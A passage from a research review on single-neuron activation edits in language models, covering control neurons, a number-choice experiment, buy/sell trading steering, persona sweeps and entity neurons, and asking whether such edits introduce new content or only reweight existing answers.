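| Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

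A current model would presumably do much better without training, but this has to be checked against hand-labelled replies for each task. Errors matter most when new content is rare. For example, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary replies will flag about ten out of 1,000 even when none contain new content.

Simple scoring rules have similar problems. Yavuz counted an answer as switched if the reply began with the intermediate step. When asked about the country where the Beatles formed, one edited model answered "Liverpool, England", which counts as a switch even though the reply contains the right answer. "Albert Einstein was born" does not count as a switch, because it begins with "Albert" instead of the expected word, "Einstein".

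### Control neurons

Each of these readouts needs a comparison with edits to other neurons. A commenter on the Gemma forum post objected that its main finding was unsurprising, because sorting neurons by gradient should turn up a few with large effects even if the neurons are random. The experimenter replied that the ranking multiplied the gradient by the difference in activation between the two prompts, so it favoured neurons that responded to the change of city.

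In another test from the same post, patching the 100 top-ranked neurons moved a logit difference by 11.06, while patching 100 random ones moved it by 0.05. This shows that the ranking finds influential neurons. But the experimenter chose the top-ranked neurons for their predicted effect on that same logit difference, so a large gap was to be expected. The gap doesn't show that these neurons represent a city, or that they do anything besides change the logit difference.

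Random neurons may also have little effect because the edit barely changes their activations. In their zeroing test, Huang and Liu compared their number neuron with 100 random neurons whose write directions had the same length. The largest increase in 17's share from zeroing one of these random neurons was 0.003. But as Huang and Liu point out, zeroing a neuron whose activation is already near zero makes almost no change, even if its write direction has the same length.

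A separate test used one control neuron and matched the size of the whole shift, $|a'-a|\,\lVert v\rVert$. The control neuron moved the log-odds of 17 against 23 by about a tenth as much as the selected neuron did. In 20 of 36 trials it moved them in the direction predicted for the selected neuron, in two it moved them in the opposite direction, and in 14 the shift was too small to classify. Getting the direction right was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, and the selected neuron stood out for the size of its effect. One control neuron is too few to show how unusual that size is.

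To control for content, Yavuz patched the same twelve neurons with activations from an unrelated riddle, which should not have promoted "Simba". This still removed 85 to 92% of the correct answer's typical lead, depending on the model. Activations from the matching question reduced the lead by 152 to 189%, enough to reverse the preference. Much of the reduction therefore came from general disruption, which the control using twelve random neurons had not revealed.

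### Readouts to report together

No single readout both detects new content and measures how strongly an edit reweights existing answers. A small set can do both, and most of it comes from the same two forward passes:

- The full-vocabulary log-probability of the promoted token before and after the edit, its baseline rank, and any other token that crosses the stated threshold.
- The log-odds between the answers of interest, along with the total probability of all permitted answers.
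- The KL divergence of the edited model from the unedited one, with the tokens that contribute most.
- Replies sampled from both models without a fixed prefix or a probability cut-off, rated blind by a judge that the experimenter has checked against human labels, with incoherent text counted separately.
- The same measurements for several control neurons given shifts of equal size, and the variation between repeated runs at the chosen numerical precision.

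If only one measurement can be added to a logit difference, the total probability of the permitted answers is probably the best choice. It requires no further forward passes, and in the tea example it falls from 0.9999 to 0.23 under edit B but barely changes under edit A.

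## A model choosing a number between 1 and 30

Huang and Liu picked this task because a request for a number between 1 and 30 has thirty correct answers, so correctness doesn't determine which one a model chooses. They use "preference" to mean how a model divides probability among valid answers in a given context. An edit can change this division without making the reply wrong, and the replies are short enough to follow digit by digit.

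Results from most tasks with several correct answers are harder to interpret than results from choosing a number. The models in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* gave the most probable correct option 55 to 74 percentage points more probability than the least probable one, but some of those options were more relevant than others. When a model is asked for any number between 1 and 30, no integer in that range is more relevant than another. Numbers still differ in their associations and in how they split into tokens, and Huang and Liu treat those influences as part of what they are studying.

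Models strongly favour some numbers over others in this task. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probability of each integer directly instead of counting samples. Asked for a random integer from 1 to 30, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.92, or 0.98 when its reply had to begin with "Answer:". The base model gave 17 a probability of 0.07. Chat tuning made the distribution less even in all 15 pairs of base and chat models that Ansari compared, though the favourite number varied from model to model.

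This makes "new content" an awkward label for numbers. On the prompt where an edit changed 17 to 15, the other 28 numbers had a combined share of about 0.0001. Any of them would count as new under a threshold of 0.001, though a reader would find them all ordinary.

### Scoring the answers

Let $h$ be the text that comes before the number in the reply. Huang and Liu compute

$$w(n) = P(\text{digits of } n\text{, then a non-digit} \mid \text{prompt}, h), \qquad q(n) = \frac{w(n)}{\sum_k w(k)}$$

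where the sum runs over all permitted integers. The non-digit keeps the answer 1 separate from the first digit of 17. When the models wrote their own opening words, $q(17)$ was 0.79 for Qwen3-4B and 0.82 for a variant called Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Qwen3-8B was split between 15, at 0.53, and 17, at 0.47.

These shares are sensitive to formatting. On six questions with the opening "The number is", the average share of 17 in Qwen3-4B was 0.284 with ordinary chat formatting and 0.854 when the prompt also contained an empty block where the model's reasoning would normally go.

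### Finding a neuron

To find candidates, Huang and Liu compared requests for a number from 1 to 30 with requests whose upper limit was 20, 35, 40 or 50. They measured how far each neuron's activation differed between the two prompts just before the number, then multiplied the difference by an estimate of the neuron's influence. They used two such estimates:

- **Perturbation probing**, a method from Liu and colleagues that needs two forward passes per prompt and no gradients. Here it measures how strongly the write direction directly favours one first digit over another.
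- **The gradient** of the log-odds of 17 against the other prompt's answer.

They searched the last quarter of the layers, kept twenty candidate neurons and zeroed each one. Zeroing a candidate had to leave the usual answers for 1–10, 1–30 and 1–100 unchanged. Among the candidates that met this condition, they chose the one that most increased the share of 17 for the range 1–40 when zeroed. This was neuron 8172 in layer 29 for both 4B models and neuron 385 in layer 29 for Qwen3-8B. No single neuron met their criterion in Qwen3-14B or in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

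This procedure is almost certain to find a neuron that makes 17 more likely on the prompts used to select it, so new wordings are a better test. Huang and Liu wrote 20 new requests for a number from 1 to 40, of which 16 to 20 were usable, depending on the model. They sampled 32 replies to each.

| Model | Replies of 17, unedited | Replies of 17, neuron zeroed | 95% interval for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
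| Qwen3-4B | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.66 to 0.92 |

By comparison, zeroing any of the 100 random control neurons raised $q(17)$ by at most 0.003, 0.000 and 0.001 in the three models.

The edit also had side effects, and no model passed every validation test Huang and Liu set in advance. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing changed the answer for the range 1–20 from 13 to 5. On 571 arithmetic problems, it changed that model's probability of the correct answer by only 0.007 on average, but by up to 0.62 on a single problem. Many of the sensitive problems were equations with two nearly tied answers, and control neurons had comparable effects on them.

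Zeroing didn't make the choices more random, either. In a separate set of prompts, the average divergence from a uniform distribution barely changed in Qwen3-4B, from 2.31 to 2.30 nats.

### Whether 17 was new

The 2507 model gave 17 in almost none of its 544 unedited replies and in 69% of the edited ones. The model may still have given 17 some probability before the edit, in which case 17 isn't new content. Huang and Liu sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.8, and this cut-off can exclude a whole group of numbers at once. For example, if the first digit is 2 with probability 0.95 and 1 with probability 0.05, the cut-off removes the 1, so the model can never answer with a number in the teens.

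Ansari found that in Qwen3-0.6B, at the same temperature, a milder top-p of 0.95 cut the number of possible answers from 30 to 5. On a second computer with a different number format, the same cut-off left 11 answers, because small rounding differences determined which tokens it kept.

For Qwen3-4B, scores computed without sampling give a better indication. Huang and Liu zeroed the neuron on twelve of their earlier prompts for 1–40, and the KL divergence of the edited answers from the unedited ones ranged from 0.64 to 6.22 nats. At 6.22 nats, the edited model's answers had become about 500 times as likely on average (geometric mean), so their average probability before the edit was at most 0.2%. At 0.64 nats, the factor is 1.9.

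Whether the edit introduces new content therefore depends on the prompt and the threshold. If an answer counts as new when its share before the edit was below 1%, the edited answers qualify on average for at least three of the twelve prompts. The divergences alone are not enough to determine whether any would qualify at 0.1%. Even where 17 qualifies, the model already prefers it when the range is 1 to 30, so the edit hardly introduced an unfamiliar answer.

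On two of the 1–40 prompts, the reply changed from 23 to 17 when the neuron was zeroed only at the position before the number. Measured before the final normalisation, the neuron's direct contribution accounted for about 7% of the shift from 2 to 1 as the first digit. Changed outputs from the feed-forward blocks in later layers, 32 to 35, accounted for about 87%.

### Why the first digit is not enough

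In the twelve 1–40 comparisons, the first digit accounted for 99.6% of the total divergence, so measuring only the first token would have missed almost none of it. The result was different for 1–30, where Huang and Liu added 1.82 to the activation of the same Qwen3-4B neuron on eighteen wordings of the request.

The edit changed the log-probabilities of the thirty numbers in a similar pattern across prompts. For sixteen of the eighteen prompts, the pattern correlated at 0.96 or higher with the median pattern from the other prompts. The edit always lowered numbers starting with 2 relative to numbers starting with 1, by a median of 0.65 nat, and 17 relative to 15, by a median of 0.28 nat.

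Huang and Liu then asked how well different kinds of prediction could reproduce the edited distributions. A prediction based only on the first digit multiplies the probabilities of 15 and 17 by the same factor, so even with exactly the right first-digit probabilities, it misses every change in the odds between numbers that share a first digit. By the chain rule for KL divergence, those changes made up 0.0291 of the total 0.0492 nat.

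| Prediction | Error removed, compared with predicting no change |
|---|---|
| First-digit changes estimated from the other prompts | 38.5% |
| Exact new first-digit probabilities | 40.9% |
| Changes to all thirty numbers estimated from the other prompts | 89.0% |

For the last row, they added each number's median change across the other seventeen prompts to the prompt's own log-probabilities and renormalised. This did much better than using the exact first-digit probabilities, so poor estimation doesn't explain why the first-digit account fails.

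The 40.9% figure is not typical of the individual prompts, though. Two prompts supplied 86% of the total divergence. The first digit accounted for 97% of the change on one of them and almost none on the other, where 17 became 15. For the remaining sixteen prompts taken together, it accounted for about 2%.

The edit can also shift the odds of the first digit substantially while causing little divergence there. On the switching prompt, the odds of a first digit of 2 against 1 fell by 0.61 nat, more than the 0.42 nat change between 17 and 15. But numbers starting with 2 had a combined probability of less than one in three million before the edit, so the fall added almost nothing to the divergence. These percentages therefore depend on both the edit and the starting distribution.

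The stronger objection to a first-token-only account is that changing only the weight of each first digit cannot turn 17 into 15. This objection doesn't depend on percentages.

The shared pattern didn't predict that switch either. It removed 88.9% of the error on the switching prompt but still put 17 ahead of 15 by 0.11 nat. Predicting no change would also have given the right top answer on the other seventeen prompts. Huang and Liu devised the comparison after collecting the data, and the prompts are close paraphrases of one another.

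They also recorded the total probability of the thirty permitted answers. On seventeen prompts, the edit changed this total by less than 0.00001, so it only moved probability among valid numbers. On the eighteenth, the only prompt where the model wrote no words before the number, the total fell from 0.836 to 0.754. The lost 8 percentage points could have gone to an opening phrase or a number written as a word, so the fall isn't evidence that the edit changed the subject.

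### From 17 to 15

The prompt that switched was a request for one integer from 1 to 30, inclusive. The table shows the shares before and after the edit.

| | Unedited | Edited | Edited ÷ unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 17 | 0.596 | 0.492 | 0.83 |
| Share of 15 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 1.26 |
| Share of 23 | 0.000000177 | 0.000000098 | 0.55 |
| Log-odds of 17 against 23 (nats) | 15.03 | 15.43 | |

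Huang and Liu had correctly predicted that this edit would favour 17 over 23. Across two neurons, 70 of 72 doses moved that comparison in the predicted direction. Their predictions covered only those two numbers, however, so this result didn't show whether the model would choose 17.

The edit ends before the model processes the 1, so it can only affect the second digit through the key-value cache. Because the neuron acts after layer 29's attention block, only layers 30 to 35 store changed keys and values for the last position before the number. Attention blocks in those layers read these entries when processing the 1, and the model picks 5 instead of 7 as the second digit.

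A key helps determine how much later positions attend to a given position, and a value is the information they take from it. To see which entries mattered, Huang and Liu swapped them between the edited and unedited runs. Swapping all the changed entries necessarily swapped the outcomes exactly, because nothing else differed between the runs.

Among the partial swaps, swapping layers 32 and 33 had the largest effect, producing about 68% of the full shift in the log-odds of 7 against 5. Putting the unedited entries into the edited run moved the log-odds from -0.03 to +0.26 and restored 17. Putting the edited entries into the unedited run moved them from +0.39 to +0.10, and the answer stayed 17. Both swaps moved the log-odds by the same amount, but the edited run started much closer to a tie. For the same two layers, swapping only the values produced about 54% of the full shift, and swapping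 only the keys produced about 14%.

### Holding the later feed-forward outputs fixed

Huang and Liu next looked at the attention heads in layer 33 that read these values. In the edited run, they replaced the output of head 26 with the output it produced when the values in layers 32 and 33 came from the unedited run. This moved the log-odds by 0.153 nat towards 7 and restored the answer 17. Doing the same to the other 31 heads together moved the log-odds by only 0.034 nat, which was just enough to restore 17 too. The written answer therefore doesn't show that the first replacement had a larger effect.

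The difference in their effects is odd, because the replacements changed the layer's output by vectors of nearly the same length. Their direct contributions to the preference for 7 over 5 were also nearly identical, at 0.022 and 0.023 nat. Something later in the model must have processed them differently.

To find out whether the last two feed-forward blocks were responsible, Huang and Liu ran both replacements again while holding those blocks' outputs fixed. They used the outputs from the edited run without any head replacement, and held them only while the model processed the first digit. The rest of the model could still respond. The effects became 0.033 and 0.031 nat, so the gap almost vanished. They repeated the test on two other prompts:

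| Prompt | Gap between the two effects (nats) | Gap with the last two blocks held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The switching prompt | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| A prompt from an earlier check | 0.045 | -0.010 |
| A new wording | 0.147 | 0.010 |

The gap therefore depended mainly on how these blocks responded. A reconstruction from the saved activations suggests that, on the switching prompt, layer 34 offset part of the effect of the 31 heads and layer 35 amplified it. Holding only layer 34 fixed would have increased the effect to 0.062 nat, and holding only layer 35 fixed would have reduced it to 0.010. Self-repair studies had already found that later layers can offset a change. In this case, two changes with the same direct effect on the digits had different final effects, so a list of the tokens that each one directly promotes would not have predicted the outcome.

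### How rare the switch was

Huang and Liu found the switch by searching 199 measured conditions, including control edits and activations patched in from other prompts. The top answer changed in no other condition. On this prompt, 17 led 15 by only 0.39 nat. The gap was at least 3.0 nats on the other seventeen prompts, and the median gap across all eighteen was 19.8 nats.

On a separate prompt, a slightly larger dose of the neuron edit lowered the log-odds of 7 against 5 from 10.93 to 10.57, but the answer stayed at 17. They also wrote twelve new wordings and tested the edit only where the unedited model answered 17. Only one wording qualified, and the edit didn't change its answer. Without any edit, five of the other wordings produced 15. Rephrasing the question produced 15 more reliably than editing the neuron did, which makes it even harder to regard that answer as new.

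Changing other neurons' activations by a large enough amount can produce less likely numbers. In a separate demonstration, lowering the activation of neuron 5371 in layer 28 by 94.7 changed 17 to 27 on both prompts reported. If 2 was as unlikely a first digit on those prompts as on the switching prompt, 27 would count as new content under any sensible threshold, even though it is just another number. But the edit was large, adding a vector more than twice as long as the feed-forward block's entire normal output.

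All the positive results come from three related Qwen3 models, and Huang and Liu traced the cached keys and values in only one of them. They don't claim to explain why the models tend to choose 17. When they copied the neuron's activation between ordinary requests and requests for equally likely numbers, the answers moved on average less than 2% of the way towards the other prompt's distribution, measured by the reduction in a divergence. Changing the neuron is an effective way to shift the model's answers, but the neuron seems to carry little of the difference that the instruction itself makes.

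### Buying and selling shares

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, studied a preference with more practical consequences. They gave five open-weight models equal amounts of matched good and bad news about each of 427 companies, and told them to answer "buy" or "sell". They scored each model's overall leaning as

$$\pi = \frac{N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}}{N_{\text{buy}} + N_{\text{sell}}}$$

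so that 1 means it always buys, -1 means it always sells and 0 is an even split.

To choose a neuron, they used gradients to make a shortlist. They then worked out which doses gave the desired scores on some of the companies and tested those doses on the rest. The edit adds the same amount to the neuron's activation at every position of the prompt and the reply. In all five models, a larger dose moved the score steadily in one direction. Three models needed an edit to reach an even split:

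| Model | Added to activation | Score before | Score after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | -11.44 | +0.575 | -0.010 | 29.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | -4.43 | +0.623 | -0.026 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +3.55 | +0.095 | +0.010 | 21.1% |

Before the edit, Qwen3-8B recommended buying about 79% of the time and selling 21%. Both answers were common across the set, so the overall change is a reweighting. But for any one company, "sell" may have been very unlikely. Park and colleagues used greedy decoding and counted the decisions, so their results don't show how close each decision was.

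The last column also shows whether the decisions shifted in one direction or were disturbed more generally. In the Qwen and Llama models, the change in score accounts for nearly all the changed decisions, so almost all of them went from "buy" to "sell". In the DeepSeek model, the change in score was equivalent to only about 4% of decisions, but 21% of decisions changed, so roughly 8% must have gone the opposite way, from "sell" to "buy". This model writes out its reasoning before it decides, so a small early change may grow more before the decision.

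The edited models still responded to the evidence. Park and colleagues varied the news from entirely bad to entirely good and fitted a curve to the scores. The unedited Qwen3-8B reached an even split only when the news was mostly bad, while the edited model did so when the news was balanced. The slope of the curve was similar, at 1.81 before the edit and 1.98 after.

The models' explanations changed along with their decisions. Before the edit, Qwen3-8B recommended buying Boeing and stressed a defence contract and more efficient production. After the edit, it recommended selling and put more emphasis on delays and cash flow, though the news items were identical. This doesn't show that the edit directly changed how the model weighed the evidence, because the required format puts the decision before the reason. The model may have written a reason to fit the decision it had just given. Supplying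 "sell" to the unedited model and letting it write the reason would test this. The DeepSeek example is better evidence of a direct effect, because the model's reasoning about Exxon Mobil diverged after 831 identical characters, before it reached a decision.

A second experiment avoids the problem of order. Qwen3-8B researched companies by searching their latest earnings calls, starting with only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the reporting period. It wrote four search queries and chose passages to read before making a recommendation. An edit of -34.42, calibrated to give an even split on this task, increased the proportion of queries about bad news by 88%. Bad news also took up a 41% larger share of the passages the model opened. The edit therefore changed what the model wrote well before it had a decision to justify. But the 88% increase is relative to the unedited model's rate,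 so the model already searched for bad news without the edit.

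## Replies about subjects the unedited model does not raise

After Huang and Liu's edit, Qwen3-4B still answered with a number between 1 and 30, and the models in the trading experiment still recommended buying or selling. Other single-neuron edits seem to change replies more. Some make a chat model claim to be a person, and others let a model answer questions about someone the prompt never names. These edits are better candidates for introducing new content, but judging them requires the unedited model's probabilities as well as the replies.

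### The sentiment unit

In the best-known early experiment of this kind, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). The network updated the values of its 4,096 units with every character, and one unit tracked whether the review so far was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone correctly classified about 92% of a standard set of film reviews.

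The researchers then held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. One value produced praise, and the opposite value produced complaints. The samples still covered different products, so the unit determined their tone while the rest of the network determined their subject.

Overwriting the unit almost certainly reweighted content the network could already produce. A network trained on Amazon reviews writes both praise and complaints without any edit, and the overwritten unit made one kind far more common. The unit isn't a neuron in the sense used for GPT-2 or Qwen, because the network had no residual stream and carried the unit's value from each character to the next. Holding that value fixed is most like an edit that stays on for the whole reply.

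### Pushing every neuron in a model

An online catalogue from 2026 reports a much larger search. Its makers pushed each of a chat model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one neuron at a time, and asked "Who are you?" after each change. The neuron count matches Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off-topic. The rest were normal replies, incoherent replies, and replies in which the model was still an assistant but a changed one.

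The makers ran the same procedure on other models. One of them, talkie, normally answers as a person of its time, so they count a claim to be an ordinary person as a normal reply. Whether a claim to be human is striking therefore depends on how the model usually answers.

How to interpret the 3.9% depends partly on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, the unedited model has only one reply to "Who are you?", so any persona must come from the push. With sampling, the unedited model might occasionally claim to be a person, but it would have to do so in 3.9% of its replies to account for the entire figure. That seems very unlikely for a model trained to identify itself as an AI.

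Labelling errors could account for more. If the labeller wrongly marked 1% of all replies as personas, about 8,800 entries would be false, a quarter of the total. The strength of the edit also matters, because a strength that is mild for one neuron can cause collapse for another.

Even with these doubts, the total is decent evidence that pushing a neuron can make a model claim another identity. The entries for particular neurons are much weaker evidence, since each rests on a single reply. Suppose that disturbing any neuron had the same 1 in 100,000 chance of making the model claim to be a lighthouse keeper. A sweep of this size would then produce about nine such claims on average, and almost certainly at least one. At 1 in a million, the chance of at least one would still be 59%. In both cases, the catalogue would probably include a "lighthouse keeper neuron" that had no special link to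 lighthouse keepers.

Asking again in different words would remove most of these accidents. If half of the 34,220 personas were accidents, and each had a 2% chance of being followed by any persona the second time, only about 340 of those 17,110 would remain. Most neurons with a dependable effect would produce a persona again. The second round would also need to check that the persona was the same, because a sailor followed by a nun would be evidence only that changing the neuron disturbs the model's identity.

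The sweep also needs a control that involves no neuron, such as adding random vectors of the same length at the same layers. If those produced personas 3.9% of the time, the choice of neuron would hardly matter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It steered models along a single direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. With a hard enough push, a model went from making up human experiences to speaking as a mystical persona. Many neurons may write partly along that direction, in which case pushing them would move the model away from its usual identity, and its training would determine which persona it adopted. One could test this by checking whether the angle between a neuron's write direction and the assistant direction predicts which pushes yield personas.

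A persona that first appears after the edit can already have been present in the model. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* argues that models already contain parts specialised for different personas, which the experimenters located by their distinct activation patterns on small sets of examples. An ordinary prompt can also get a model to play a fisherman or a nun, so that ability doesn't depend on the edit. The edit might only make the persona appear after a question that the model normally answers with "I am an AI".

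### How likely the personas were beforehand

The catalogue's counts cover only the edited model's replies, and baseline probabilities from the unedited model are missing. A single forward pass of the unedited model over the question and a finished persona reply gives the baseline probability of every token in the reply, so scoring all 34,220 replies would take far less computing than the sweep itself.

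The first token would often fail to distinguish a persona from a normal reply, since "I am Qwen" and "I am a fisherman" both begin with "I". The third word may not distinguish them either, because a model can also call itself "a large language model". "I am a fisherman" and "I am a large language model" first differ at the fourth word. The useful figures are therefore the probability of "fisherman" after "I am a" and the probability that the unedited model would produce "I am a".

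Scores for the whole reply would also show which words are improbable. If "fisherman" has a probability of one in a million but every later word is ordinary given the words before it, the edit only had to change that one word. If the later words are improbable too, the neuron must have kept affecting word choice after "fisherman".

The off-topic replies should get the same treatment, and there may be more reason for it, because a model that starts discussing fish has changed the subject, while one that claims to be a fisherman has still answered the question. The makers counted incoherent replies separately, so the off-topic group shouldn't be mostly incoherent text, though a labeller could still mistake fluent boilerplate for a real change of subject.

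### Retesting published neurons

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, tested four neurons that others had named and published in a catalogue called Neuronary. They wanted one that would make Qwen3.5-4B play a guarded but occasionally warm texting partner, and none of the four did.

| Published name | What happened in the character's replies |
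|---|---|
| Partner | Words such as "partner" appeared, without the intended attitude |
| Sleepy | The character brought up sleep |
| Second Guesser | The model echoed the prompt or stepped out of character |
| Secret obsession | The text became repetitive and incoherent |

"Sleepy" comes closest to a model raising an unrelated subject, such as horses when asked about the weather, because the incoming messages weren't chosen to be about sleep. But Chawla and Dhiman describe these replies without counting them, and people do mention being tired when they text friends. We would need to know how often the unedited character brings up sleep before calling this new content.

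Chawla and Dhiman then searched for their own neuron. They wrote guarded and eager replies to the same eight messages, and ranked neurons by how much their contribution to the residual stream differed between the two kinds of reply. This led them to neuron 7515 in layer 9, which they pushed by adding a vector 30% as long as a typical residual stream at that layer, close to 0.3 of Liu's budget. Three language models, which were not told which condition each reply came from, rated how distant the character seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

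| Condition | Mean distance, across the three raters |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.08–1.17 |
| Three random neurons in the same layer, same dose | 1.17–2.00 |
| Neuron 7515 | 2.58–2.96 |

Changing random neurons also raised the coldness ratings in most cases, so part of the apparent coldness is probably a general effect of disturbing the model. Without these controls, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the chosen neuron. A human reviewer who compared the replies blind found many pairs about equally distant, but any differences the reviewer noticed were in the expected direction.

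A colder tone is mostly a reweighting of token preferences, but it sometimes changed what the reply was about. When asked for 9 times 6, the edited character answered "Who cares about math" in some trials. It gave the correct answer in one of three trials at this dose, while the unedited character did so in all three. Three trials are far too few to call the refusal new, because the results are compatible with the unedited character avoiding the question up to 63% of the time.

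The persona sometimes reverted to calling itself an AI, so Chawla and Dhiman added a line to the prompt telling the model that it was "a real person, not an assistant". It then called itself an AI less often. This model can evidently claim to be human with little difficulty, and how readily it does so depends on the prompt.

### Neurons for people and places

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) present the most carefully controlled evidence for a neuron that brings in a particular subject. They looked for neurons that respond to one entity, such as a person, city or country, whatever the prompt says about it. For Donald Trump, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name.

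Neurons differ greatly in how active they usually are. The researchers therefore converted each activation into a standardised value $z$, which counts how many standard deviations it lies from the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. They ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

with both taken over the prompts about one entity. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 100. One with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5 scores only 20, because it responds less consistently. The researchers took the top neuron for each of 200 popular entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

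For Barack Obama, the top neuron was number 10941 in layer 2. It was still the top neuron for most misspellings and variants of his name, and the researchers found a similar pattern for acronyms such as "FBI" and for "Paris" in other languages. The neuron therefore seems to respond to the person rather than to one spelling of his name.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by negative numbers. They scored recall so that 1 meant normal and 0 meant no better than for an unfamiliar name. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by -3 reduced recall of facts about Obama to 0.12, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons passed a similar test. The researchers present this as evidence that the model needs the neuron. But multiplying an activation $a$ by -3 moves the stream by $-4a\,v$, four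 times as far as zeroing does, so the large shift in the opposite direction may also contribute to the drop in recall. Zeroing the activation would test need more directly.

### Answering questions about someone the prompt doesn't name

The next experiment bears most directly on whether changing a neuron introduces new content. Yona and colleagues took questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", with a literal X in place of the name. They replaced the model's internal vector at X with an average over many entities, so that it in effect represented an unspecified entity. Then they set a single neuron at that position to the value it takes when the prompt contains the real name.

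The test used 109 questions that the model could already answer when the name was present. Success meant that the first token of a correct answer was among the five most likely next tokens.

| What they put at X | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The average vector alone | 1.8% |
| The average vector and another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| The average vector and the matching neuron | 63.3% |

The control with another entity's neuron shows that setting just any such neuron doesn't bring out the right answer, so the content depended on which neuron the researchers chose. Using several neurons instead of one barely helped, raising the number of entities that passed from 41 to 42 out of 79.

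This looks much more like new content than the switch from 17 to 15 does. The question contains no hint of Obama, and in at least 67 of the 109 cases the right token entered the top five from outside it. Under Lin and colleagues' cut-offs, all of those tokens count as "shifted" because they started below third place. The answers presumably came from later layers, as when suppressing "Texas" led to another state's capital.

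However, ranks alone don't show that the edited model would write the answer, or that the answer was practically impossible before the edit. "Michelle" is a common name and a reasonable guess for the name of somebody's spouse.

The choice of neurons and injection strengths may also exaggerate the result. The researchers chose the strength separately for each entity from a small set of values, and they acknowledge that this can give more optimistic results than using one fixed strength for all. They used only the 131 neurons that had passed their earlier filter, which, according to their description of the method, included a comparison with no injection and with the wrong neuron. If they made that comparison on the same questions, the filter itself produced some of the gap between 63.3% and 1.8%.

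The top neuron didn't pass the filter for 69 of the 200 popular entities, and coverage is worse for less popular ones. Even with a neuron that passed, the model left 40 of the 109 questions unanswered. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the six other models tested, which included Llama, Mistral and another Qwen generation.

The design also doesn't show whether a neuron can change the subject or only fill in a blank. The question "Who is the spouse of X?" all but requires a person as the answer, and the average vector prepares the model for one. Changing the subject would mean, for example, that the Obama neuron made the model mention Obama when asked how to boil an egg. Yona and colleagues describe their test as movement among entities, starting from the average one, and they don't claim that one neuron can create an entity from nothing.

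### Knowledge or patterns of words

An older dispute concerns whether neurons like these hold knowledge at all. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched the model BERT for what they called "knowledge neurons", which contribute to particular facts, such as the capital of a country. Suppressing the neurons for a fact lowered the probability of the correct answer by roughly 30% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about as much. In the reply, an increase of that size is a mild reweighting of an answer that already had some probability.

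Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, argued that the name "knowledge neuron" was misleading. They applied the same methods to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun, and found neurons for grammar too. Since few people would say that a model stores "these books" as a fact about the world, they concluded that such neurons govern patterns in the model's choice of tokens. They also found that changing the neurons' activations often shifted the probabilities without changing the top answer. Models edited with a different method, which changes weights to edit facts, often failed to carry a new fact over to its reverse or to a synonym, although someone who had learned the fact would be expected to do so.

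Yona and colleagues' design partly answers this objection. Dai and colleagues used paraphrases of a single fact, all with the same answer, so a neuron that merely promotes the answer token would score well. Yona and colleagues' entity prompts ask about different attributes, such as origin and role, whose answers share no token. A neuron that stays active across all of these prompts, and across spellings, probably does more than promote one output word.

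But the robustness to spelling concerns what activates the neuron, not what happens when someone sets it. The injection test scores only the first token of an answer, so it measures almost exactly what Niu and colleagues said these neurons control. To answer them fully, one would set the Obama neuron and test facts in both directions, conclusions that require combining facts, and whether full sentences stay consistent with each other.

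Whether a neuron brings in an identity or only promotes a word does not settle whether the reply contains new content. "These" after a prompt that calls for "this" could count as new by any probability threshold, and an answer drawn from real knowledge could be only a reweighting. The distinction does affect how much one expects to follow from the first token. If the neuron brings in an identity, the rest of the reply should fit that identity even where the wording is free. If it only promotes a word, the rest has to come from the model's ordinary reaction to that word.

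### How far the opening words carry a reply

The first-token swaps in *Beyond the Opening* show that a model's opening words can have a strong and lasting effect on the rest of its output. "Okay" and "Alright" usually lead to long reasoning, and "First" and "To" to short reasoning. The table gives the average number of tokens that three small models wrote on school mathematics problems after the first 200, when the first token was replaced and the other 199 were kept the same.

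| Model | Long opening kept | Changed to "First" | Short opening kept | Changed to "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 525 | 48 | 510 |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 347 | 43 | 75 |
| Llama-8B | 1,348 | 666 | 47 | 235 |

The change didn't simply confuse the models. With "First" as the new opening, accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

Attention back to the first token explains much of this. The experimenters compared the next-token probabilities under the two openings, "First" and "Okay", at every position. The 10% of positions that differed most accounted for 69 to 82% of the total difference. When the experimenters stopped the model from attending to the first token at sensitive positions like these, the gap in length between outputs with the two openings shrank by 51 to 96%.

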